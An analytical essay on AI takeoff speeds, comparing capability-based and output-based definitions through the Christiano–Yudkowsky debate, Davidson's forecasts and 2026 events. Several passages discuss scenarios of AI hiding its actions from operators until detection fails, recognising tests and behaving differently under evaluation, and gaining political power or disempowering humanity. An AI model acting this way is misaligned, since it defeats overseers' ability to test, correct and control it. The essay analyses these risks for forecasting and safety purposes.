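Christiano expects a takeoff that is slow by both definitions. Suppose world output grows by 8% in 2030, then by 14%, 22%, 32% and 45% over the next four years. By the end of 2034, output is more than two and a half times its level at the end of 2030. It then grows by 70% in 2035 and 110% in 2036, the first one-year doubling. AI reaches human level in 2033 and superintelligence in 2035, after it has already been changing the economy for years.

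The agreement between the two definitions is fairly narrow. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano guessed that AI's impact would take about a year to double around the time it matched people's impact. He also suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If capability also doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, it would rise eightfold in 21 months. This path would be fast by the capability definition if the cutoff were two years instead of one.

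Both measures can also show a fast takeoff. Davidson points out that an AI company might prefer to use its best systems for research instead of renting them out, because better AI speeds up the research. Once that feedback ends, perhaps after the company has superhuman AI, it has an incentive to deploy its systems. The company that reached AGI in January 2030 and superintelligence in September might then spend 2031 preparing products. If world output grows by 15% in 2031 and 140% in 2032, it will have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast by output too.

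Even two measures based on output can give different verdicts on the same path. Davidson also uses the ratio between successive doubling times, calling a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In one of his examples, doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. The step from eight years to two has a ratio of 4, so the path is fast by his standard. It is slow by Christiano's test because the two-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of the ratios would be 3 or 4 and that later ones would settle slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

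### Futures without a one-year doubling

Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to its trend until an AI suddenly ends the world. He argued in 2021 that regulation and institutional inertia limit growth more than technology does. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Governments could already raise output greatly by allowing more immigration and housebuilding, but they don't, and the rules that stop people from building houses would also stop AIs. He also expected the most advanced prototypes to be far ahead of anything companies could sell, so the first AI to transform the economy would be one powerful enough to ignore the rules.

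Suppose world output grows 3% a year until June 2032, when a superhuman AI takes over within days and kills everyone. By Bostrom's measure, the takeoff may have been extremely fast. The output definition doesn't apply, because output never doubled within a year.

Christiano thought that AI companies would by then be investing trillions of dollars in research and probably earning trillions too. Yudkowsky said his own view almost ruled this out. This disagreement is much more useful than one about the final days because people can check spending and revenue figures while there is still time to act on them. Large revenues would not refute everything Yudkowsky expects, because an industry earning $2 trillion a year would account for about 1% of world output, and a takeover could still come long before output doubled.

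In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put about a 15% chance on a similar case, in which AI adds less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, outside AI research, before some AI could disempower humanity. He did not go higher because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower anyone. Another reason was that people train AI to do valuable work and try to prevent it from seizing power. Davidson called this estimate especially fragile, and it rested partly on his view that AGI was unlikely by 2030.

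Superhuman AI might also arrive without a catastrophe or a one-year doubling. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Sarma and colleagues cite them, among others, on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electric power.

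Lags that long would keep growth well below Christiano's thresholds. Suppose AI eventually triples world output, with the gain spread evenly over 30 years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year. Growth would then be about 7% a year, and output would double in a little over ten years. Even if AI increased output tenfold, growth would be about 11% a year and output would double in six and a half years. By Christiano's test this takeoff is neither slow nor fast, whether AI took eight months or 20 years to become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend quite this combination of long lags and superhuman AI, since they offer their view as an alternative to expecting superintelligence.

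Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will face the same lags as earlier technologies, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Fast adoption is weaker evidence than it looks, since factories had electric lights and motors long before they reorganised production around them. The stronger reason is that AI might do the reorganising itself, which no earlier technology could.

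### Davidson's forecasts for aligned and misaligned AI

Whether impact comes after capability or overtakes it may depend on alignment. If AI is aligned, Davidson weakly expected impact to take longer. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually being used for 20% of them to being used for more than 95%. Besides ordinary delays, he expected workers and organisations that stood to lose from AI to resist it. He also expected people to be reluctant to hand over important decisions, such as those of government, even with strong evidence that the AI was safe.

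Even if AI's abilities develop on the same dates, takeoff can be fast or slow by output depending on how quickly firms adopt AI. In the extreme case where every task is essential, and output doubles whenever people's share of the tasks halves, takeoff is narrowly fast by output if firms use AI as soon as it can do the work. If use instead spreads evenly from 20% to 95% of tasks over ten years, people's share falls by 7.5 percentage points a year. Output first doubles within a year when their share drops from 15% to 7.5%. In the four years before that, their share drops from 45% to 15% and output triples, so takeoff is slow by output.

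Davidson thinks aligned AI could spread faster. For example, a superhuman system might persuade regulators, honestly and with good arguments, to let it cure diseases. He expects AI's impact on AI research to keep up with its capability, because regulation is weaker there and companies have a strong reason to use their own systems.

If AI is misaligned, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capability. People's decisions about where to use AI limit its effect on the world until misaligned systems first realise that together they could disempower humanity, and try to. AI might improve steadily for three years under strict rules, with almost no effect on output, and then have most of its impact in a few days.

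## Arguments that switch definitions between premise and conclusion

The two definitions can give different answers about the same takeoff, so inferring a claim about output from one about capability, or the reverse, requires a further premise about how quickly new abilities change the economy. Arguments about takeoff often leave that premise out. In the five arguments below, a label after each numbered step shows whether it concerns capability, output or the connection between them.

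### A slightly weaker AI comes first, so nearly as much growth comes first

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano reasons roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one (capability).
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast (connection).
3. So a four-year doubling of world output will come before the first one-year doubling (output).

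Christiano connects the two definitions openly, so he hasn't confused them. But his conclusion that output will double before a much better AI exists also requires the slightly worse AI to arrive years earlier and enough businesses to use it.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky called the inference that slightly worse AI would produce nearly as much growth "massively invalid". He granted that a powerful invention always has some precursor, but said the precursor might contain 19 of the 20 key ideas and still have almost none of the effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it actually could, but earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. He knew of no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year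 earlier and handled 10% as many transactions.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, they would probably catch it, so it has good reason to wait. Once it can hide everything, it can act. Its effect on the world then goes from nothing to a great deal, even if its ability to hide its actions improved smoothly.

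Yudkowsky's main example was chimpanzees, which he estimated have at least 95% of the brain mechanisms that people have but less than 10% of people's impact on their environment. If AI follows the same pattern, it will have little economic effect until shortly before it overtakes people.

Christiano's essay had anticipated this example. It argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution was selecting them for survival and reproduction, not for technology. When a process optimises one quantity, that quantity tends to change gradually, while others can change abruptly. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise gradually. If the ability to reason about any subject makes AI much more useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, and the first systems to have it will be weak.

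Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution selected for, a fairly small number of genetic changes turned an animal suited to chimpanzee problems into one that could eventually build nuclear plants. He inferred that small changes in design can make a mind much more general, and that AI developers might come across such a change. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by treating smooth progress as the default and then finding reasons to set aside each counterexample. But he allowed that gradient descent, the standard method of training AI through many small adjustments, might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

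Christiano's answer weakens the chimpanzee example, because a jump in something nobody was optimising is poor evidence about something thousands of engineers are optimising. But it doesn't show that usefulness will rise smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of his answer, raises the possibility that people won't continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If they overlook one for years and then find it, usefulness could jump even though it was their goal all along. The critique's author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result.

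One commenter under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* defended Christiano by arguing that the goal matters more than the optimiser's skill. Evolution selected changes for their immediate effect on fitness, and culture had no immediate benefit. Developers who judge AI by its usefulness would value something like culture from the beginning, so they could be as bad at optimising as evolution and still make continuous progress. This argument works for improvements that help a little when partly complete, but not for an idea that does nothing until all its parts are in place.

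Large leaps that people could have made many years earlier seem to be rare in very profitable technologies. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, which defends the possibility of a sudden breakthrough, concedes this and lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The history therefore favours Christiano, though few past technologies could help design their own successors.

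Christiano also relied on how much money developers would be spending. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system that far outperformed its predecessors with few new ideas. Christiano thought this happened because mostly individual programmers had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up. He did not expect such easy gains to remain in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that the money might go to the wrong part of the field. Someone could spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, just as the first atomic reactor was a small project compared with all military research.

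Christiano thinks that earlier systems would have done whatever the decisive system could do, in a weaker form. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done so in a month, and that one would have taken off first. By the same reasoning, a still earlier system would have needed a year or more, so self-improvement would begin at about the speed of human research. This argument supports a more gradual rise in capability, but it doesn't show that businesses would have time to double world output along the way.

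Yudkowsky thought that AI wouldn't double the economy before someone used it to build a better AI. He allowed five years for businesses to adopt the first AI and for output to double, and asked why nobody would build the better one in that time. He also thought that laws would limit AI's effect on the economy. Flawless machine translation could come years before AGI, but the legal barriers to trade and migration would remain. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators approved the car.

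Christiano replied that there was plenty to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments might refuse to let people build them, but thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the entire developed world rejects open borders, so governments can make the same costly choice without coordinating.

By the end of the conversation, Christiano had come to see that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to suddenly produce a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could suddenly produce one that could end the world. The two disagreed about both how quickly ability would grow and how ability turns into output. Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP still felt alien to him and probably hid some important point of disagreement.

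Christiano and Yudkowsky found one observation that would favour Christiano's view. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI, rather than by recovery from a pandemic, would look like the beginning of what Christiano had forecast. This condition is much weaker than the four-year doubling, since an economy growing at 10% a year takes more than seven years to double. Christiano worried that even this evidence might come too late to help.

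Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect AI to earn large sums before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. But for the four-year doubling, he needs to assume several years of widespread use, and that premise is much less secure. He later estimated a 40–50% chance that takeoff will be fast as measured by output, which suggests that he doesn't take the premise for granted either.

### AI has barely moved the economy, so takeoff will be sudden or will not happen

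Other people start from the economic statistics:

1. AI and other recent software have added little to economic growth (output).
2. Regulation and other bottlenecks will keep their contribution small (output).
3. So AI will advance suddenly, or it will never become very powerful (capability).

An essay about AI and growth used online video as an example of a popular technology that had not meaningfully contributed to economic growth. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant thought its argument made a discontinuous takeoff more likely. Another objected that the argument concerned AI's effect on the economy and did not show how fast AI's abilities would improve. The argument was therefore evidence against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, but not against a slow takeoff without them.

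Someone then quoted Christiano's test, and the objector realised that the group had been using "takeoff" in two senses. The participant who had raised the idea said that AI's abilities might still progress slowly, but its impact was more likely to be discontinuous.

Weak growth could show that capability will jump only if growth followed capability closely. But if regulatory bottlenecks hold growth down whatever AI can do, as the argument assumes, growth is very weak evidence about capability. Even if growth did follow capability closely, weak growth would show only that AI isn't very capable yet.

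The revised conclusion, that AI's impact will be sudden, needs a different premise, that the bottlenecks give way almost everywhere at about the same time. One participant expected some countries to adopt the technology first and others to follow when they saw themselves falling behind. Suppose the first countries produce 10% of world output and grow by 30% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. World output then grows by about 6% a year. Once adopters produce 30% of world output, it grows by 11%, and once they produce 60%, it grows by 19%, fast enough to double in four years. World growth might pass through all these rates even if each country changed its laws overnight.

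Weak growth today also doesn't make takeoff much more likely to be fast by output. In Christiano's additive model, takeoff is slow by output if AI output multiplies by 2.5 every year. Yet eight years before the first one-year doubling of world output, AI produces only about 0.13% as much as people do, which economists would hardly notice. They wouldn't notice AI output early on if it grew tenfold a year either, so the absence of a visible effect doesn't distinguish the two cases until quite late.

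The sceptical version of the argument concludes that AI will never transform the economy. Cowen comes closest to it. He guesses that AI will raise growth by half a percentage point a year, and he notes that growth has stayed near 2% through the Great Depression and several major wars. An economy growing at 2.5% instead of 2% doubles in 28 years instead of 35, and after three decades it is about 16% larger than it would have been. Cowen calls this a relatively slow takeoff. Under Christiano's test, it would count as neither slow nor fast. Cowen hasn't switched definitions, because his forecast is about the economy, but anyone who cites it as evidence that superintelligence is far off has switched them.

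Concluding from weak growth so far that growth will always be weak assumes that AI able to do a whole job would affect the economy much as today's software does. Online video helps people work and learn, but it doesn't replace the whole workforce. Growth figures also miss some of its benefits. One participant in the discussion had used online videos to fix several things at home instead of hiring a professional, which reduces measured output even though the repairs get done. The long stability of growth is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could operate without workers, because all past technologies needed them.

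### AI has improved gradually since 2018, so the slow-takeoff side was right

A third argument starts from the record since Christiano published his essay:

1. AI has improved through a long series of modest steps (capability).
2. People who expected a slow takeoff predicted this, and their opponents did not (capability).
3. So events have shown that takeoff is slow (output).

A critic in another online exchange asked what evidence from those years could have settled the matter. The critic remembered the old debates as mostly about how fast progress would be once AI was far more advanced than it is today. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by doublings of world output, and the world had seen no such doubling, nor any discernible effect of AI on world GDP. Takeoff in his sense had not started, so people had had little chance to see whether it was slow.

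Another participant answered that takeoff had begun, unexpectedly, before AGI. People used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but developers had built programs that were not AGI and still had abilities that most people once assumed would require it. These programs were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The critic replied that Christiano's claim was about society, which he expected to be transformed before the most powerful AI arrived. Since society clearly had not been transformed, anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or who expected AGI very soon, was describing a takeoff that Christiano would call fast.

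The critic was right that gradual improvement in AI is not a slow takeoff as measured by world output. But Christiano's test doesn't specify when takeoff starts, and a four-year doubling could already be under way without anyone being able to tell. The important quantity is the growth still needed to complete the doubling. If world output grew by 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years.

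Yudkowsky's side also probably didn't predict anything different. In his 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without any sign of AGI. His confident predictions were about what would happen after AI crossed some threshold of generality. He also disputed that progress had been gradual, and counted AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as jumps. Christiano complained that a view compatible with almost anything beforehand shouldn't get credit for what happens, but by the same standard, gradual progress can't count heavily against it.

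Gradual progress supports one part of Christiano's case, that AI's usefulness rises smoothly when developers aim for it. Concluding that takeoff will be slow by the output definition also requires assuming that AI's economic contribution will keep growing at a moderate pace until world output has doubled over four years, which nothing observed since 2018 guarantees.

Some people nevertheless think the doubling has begun. One commentator quoted Christiano's test and wrote that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from the same progress. Faster AI progress made him more confident that takeoff would be fast by output. He expected superintelligence within a few years, and he expected output to double in a year or less once it existed, so he thought weaker systems would not have time to spread through the economy and double it first.

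Kokotajlo had made a similar argument some years before. He argued that if AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output would double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Short timelines were therefore in tension with a slow takeoff, as measured by output. Some forecasters mainly doubted the short timelines, whereas Kokotajlo mainly doubted the slow takeoff. Two years of ordinary growth since the start of 2025 have made it harder to believe in both together.

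Unlike the argument from gradual progress, Kokotajlo's connects capability to output, through the premise that superintelligence quickly makes output double within a year. If that premise is false, his conclusion doesn't follow. In the earlier example, an AI company reaches superintelligence in September 2030 but output first doubles within a year in 2040, so timelines are short and takeoff is still slow by output. The strength of his inference therefore depends on the case for rapid deployment after superintelligence.

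A third participant thought the outcome was close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, using the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia as a rough stand-in for the wealth AI creates. Under the output definition, takeoff would be slow if Nvidia's value kept doubling or tripling every year, and fast if it quadrupled. That cutoff resembles the threefold threshold in Christiano's model, but a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, not what it produces in one. The participant admitted that the measure was wrong.

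### Early AGI makes takeoff slower, so early AGI is safer

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning without endorsing it:

1. A slow takeoff is safer because it gives researchers, governments and the public time to respond to powerful AI (partly capability, partly output).
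2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes early (capability).
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it (partly capability, partly output).
4. So the safest path combines early AGI with a slow takeoff (capability).

Altman defined takeoff by capability, as the progress from the first AGI to more powerful successors. But several of the benefits depend on people using AI widely. According to the reconstruction, the most useful time for regulation comes after companies deploy very powerful systems and before they deploy AGI. Under Altman's definition, that period ends before takeoff starts. The argument therefore needs the further premise that early AGI would also give society longer to live with the powerful systems that precede it.

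The main reason to expect early AGI to slow takeoff is compute overhang, computing power that exists but that developers aren't yet using to build AI. Suppose the available computing power doubles every year and governments ban large training runs for three years. When the ban ends, developers can immediately use eight times as much as before, and AI may improve abruptly. If developers instead use new computing power as soon as it becomes available, no overhang builds up.

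This would make one kind of jump less likely, but it wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. It also assumes that chip production will continue during a pause in AI development. One commenter thought chip production might be easier to slow down than AI development, because it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

The other reason is that an agreement to slow down seemed easier to reach in 2023 than it might be later, because there were only a handful of leading AI companies, all Western and most publicly concerned about AI risk. But having few companies doesn't ensure restraint. Sarma and colleagues report that four of them released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly taking the lead on capability benchmarks.

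Several readers objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can bring AGI forward, but the technology may determine how fast takeoff is after that. One reader compared two possible worlds. If takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, accelerating reduces the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, accelerating raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, accelerating raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%. With these numbers, accelerating is better even if the second world has only a 3% probability. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, which the argument was supposed to establish.

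Another reader estimated that, if better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, a pause might gain six months now and lose three months later, when AI is more powerful. Developers should then reject the pause only if a month later is worth more than twice as much as a month now. A third reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would easily justify rejecting the pause. That conclusion would not hold if most of the value came from the period when society was adapting to weaker systems.

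The missing premise holds for only some of the benefits. Researchers who use each generation of AI to help align the next need the steps between generations to be small, and they can do much of this work before the public has access to the systems. Regulation and public adaptation depend more on experience with deployed systems, which companies could provide by releasing each system promptly while taking longer to build the next. Early deployment therefore doesn't require early AGI. And if slow takeoff is defined by output, then, as Kokotajlo points out, the earlier AGI arrives, the less time there is for a four-year doubling to come first.

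### Full automation comes decades after human-level AI, so deployment takes decades

The last argument comes from reading a survey question about capability as if it were about deployment:

1. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 (capability).
2. They gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116, and full automation requires deployment (output).
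3. So they expect decades to pass between AI that can do all work and an economy in which it does (connection).

The second step relies on how Sarma and colleagues read the survey in the summary of their report for the research organisation RAND. They don't draw the conclusion about deployment lag, but a reader who relied on the summary easily could. The mistake is surprising because in the report itself they distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

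*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's questions about full automation and about tasks both included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both dates are therefore forecasts of capability, and the 69 years between them can't be read as a deployment lag.

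The argument could still hold if respondents ignored the instruction and answered about adoption. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility, but they don't know what caused the gap and offer several other explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Before the question on full automation, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

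Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so wording can produce a gap of many years without any difference between capability and deployment. Later in their report, Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as an example of such a framing effect, and this explanation fits the survey better than their summary does.

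The previous survey makes the deployment reading even less plausible. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. If the gap measured deployment lag, researchers would have cut their estimate of that lag by 35 years in a single year. Finding out how long they expect deployment to take would require asking the same people when machines could do a job and when machines will actually be doing most of it.

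## What each definition can settle about alignment risk

Much of the interest in takeoff speed comes from the belief that a slower takeoff would be safer. Speed could affect alignment risk by changing how much time researchers have for safety work, how far each AI system surpasses the last one they tested, or what the rest of the world is like when dangerous AI arrives. Each of these effects requires a different measure.

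| How speed could matter | What one would want to know | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research time | How long researchers can study AI that resembles superintelligence before superintelligence exists | Capability interval |
| Step size | How much more capable each system is than the last one researchers tested | Continuity |
| State of the world | Whether people see the danger, institutions can respond and rival systems exist | Output criterion, at best |

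### Research time and step size

Some alignment problems may appear only in very capable systems. Suppose researchers can't properly study how an AI deceives its overseers until AI reaches human level. They then have until superintelligence arrives, which could be eight months or eight years later, to find a remedy that will work on it. The growth of world output in the meantime doesn't directly affect how long they have.

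Months are only a rough measure of how much alignment research can be done, because AI could do much of the work. One reader of Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* suggested counting the time left for alignment both by the clock and in doublings of the economy, since someone could expect very little time by one measure and plenty by the other. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, eight months would allow 80 months of work at the old pace. But if the crucial experiment needed a two-month training run, researchers could run it only four times in a row in those eight months.

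A longer takeoff can also mean that AGI arrives sooner. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, making takeoff two years shorter in his model delays AGI by three years, because weaker AI starts helping with AI research later. For example, if the longer takeoff runs from 2030 to 2035, the shorter one runs from 2035 to 2038. With the shorter takeoff, alignment researchers have three more years before AGI but two fewer years to work with systems close to it. Which takeoff is safer depends on how much of the alignment research needs those systems.

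The size of the steps between AI systems matters because developers judge new systems partly by old ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as evidence that the company's current ones probably don't have severe undetected misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, tests of earlier models would be a poor guide to later ones.

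The capability interval can't rule out such jumps, because an eight-year takeoff might consist of almost no progress for seven years and a leap in the eighth. A short takeoff can also happen without a jump. Davidson gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around human level, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the old rate happening all at once. But even with continuous progress, he saw about a 15% chance that AI would go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100% in under a year.

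The size of the steps also depends on how often developers test their systems. If AI's capability doubles every month, a company that tests monthly will find each system twice as capable as the last one it tested. A company that tests every six months will find each one 64 times as capable, although progress is just as continuous. Testing more often would shrink the steps without slowing AI progress.

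Tests help only if an AI behaves the same way outside them. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned in a November lecture that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. Successive systems could improve at this in small steps and pass every test until one was able to act freely, much like Yudkowsky's AI that waits until it can hide everything.

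### The point of no return

Christiano thought output would be a good indicator of the state of the world, because most people would notice if AI doubled the economy. But they might notice only after the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo has argued that forecasters should care about this point. It could come when a misaligned system seizes power, but Kokotajlo thought it would probably come earlier, perhaps when a company deploys such a system or finishes training it. People might also lose their influence gradually.

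Kokotajlo argues that AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays. For example, AI able to run most businesses might exist at the start of 2028 and take three years to spread widely enough to raise growth. AI with the political skill to block any effective response might appear at the start of 2029 but need only six months to succeed. The point of no return would then come in mid-2029, 18 months before growth accelerates. With other dates, growth could accelerate first. Anyone who uses output as a proxy for the point of no return therefore has to explain why the two sets of capabilities, and the two delays, should match.

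Kokotajlo gave several reasons why AI might gain political power before it transforms the economy. One is that a single very intelligent AI costing $1 million a day to run could direct a political faction from behind the scenes. A government or large company could afford that, at $365 million a year, but a million such AIs would cost $365 trillion a year, far more than the world produces. An AI could also win without conquest. If few people are calling for stronger safeguards, it only has to help persuade those in power that the existing ones work, which many respected people will probably be saying already.

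The point of no return might not require an AI with goals of its own. A company or government that dismisses AI risk could use persuasive AI to win the argument, or persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem together.

Christiano now describes similar dangers, which don't require any growth in world output. Gibbs quotes him as saying that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

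Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. In the year 1000, it was unclear which region's people and culture would come to dominate. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Societies outside Europe could by then do little to prevent European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on much the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

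Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years of change from 1700 to 1850 would take 1.5 to 15 years.

One critic of the precedent replied that growth in Europe was already unusually fast by 1700, and gave population estimates that imply these yearly growth rates:

| Period | World | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
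| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

British growth nearly tripled after 1500, which supports the critic. But Spain, which conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, grew hardly any faster than before. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries would be a better indicator than world output, and said that after the exchange he saw the precedent as weaker support for his view. The precedent is still a real case of one group gaining lasting control before world output took off. But we can't infer from a single case how likely this is with AI, particularly as the Europeans' rivals had not built the Europeans and could not test them first.

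Kokotajlo later reported discussing his argument with Christiano, who still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought so because he expects AI products to have short development cycles, which would let each generation speed up the economy before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his position.

Christiano's reply weakens one of Kokotajlo's premises, that new technology takes years to affect growth. But faster development might also shorten the time an AI needs to gain political power. And even if output accelerates before people lose control, it may not have doubled over four years by then. Suppose that after a year of 3% growth, output grows by 10%, 18% and 25%, and people lose control at the end of the last year. They have had nearly three years of extraordinary growth as a warning, but output has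 risen by only 67% in four years.

Davidson's 2023 estimate comes closest to a probability for Kokotajlo's scenario. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy outside AI research. The estimate is low partly because he expected companies to pursue the easiest commercial uses, to make money and attract investment, even if they kept their best systems for research. He also thought other companies might specialise in serving the wider economy.

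Davidson's 85% was the chance that AI would add $3 trillion to world output first, which falls far short of an economic transformation. On his figures, $3 trillion was about 3% of world output, or roughly one year's ordinary growth. If AI took three years to add that much, it would raise growth by about one percentage point a year. Doubling world output would require an extra $100 trillion.

### What made people notice in 2026

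Output could still be a useful indicator of awareness if most people take AI seriously only once it changes the economy. An early test came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's proposal that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that others can verify that company's commitments. In a second essay in November, Amodei outlined laws that would let governments block risky training and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build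 the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

AI had changed output very little by then, so these warnings can't have been a response to an economic transformation. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and he called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

People were responding more to what AI could do and to things going wrong. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that AI leaders were warning that AI was advancing faster than the ability to keep it safe. A reader replying to Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) mentioned recent front-page stories about rogue AIs committing crimes and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

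People can become alarmed about AI years before it doubles the economy, so a takeoff that is fast by output need not catch everyone by surprise. It is safer to infer that a takeoff that is slow by output would come with warning, because a four-year doubling of world output would be very hard to miss.

However, the early alarm was uneven. Employees and executives of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, so their alarm is poor evidence about the public. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one speaker argued that if developers paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

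Awareness also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2021 to the prediction in Christiano's essay that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before the most powerful AI arrived. He pointed out that everyone knew about the Covid pandemic, but regulators kept working at their usual slow pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed.

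Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators raises the same doubt. Gyges argues that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. If that is right, awareness has so far produced an institution that depends on the company it is supposed to check. Output figures couldn't reveal this weakness, or show whether a four-year doubling came from one company's AI or from a hundred competing systems.

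### How hard alignment is

Yudkowsky thinks a four-year doubling wouldn't change the outcome. In a scenario he imagined, a company uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters in several rich countries to open their borders and allow housebuilding. World output doubles over four years, as Christiano predicted, but developers then build AGI and everyone still dies.

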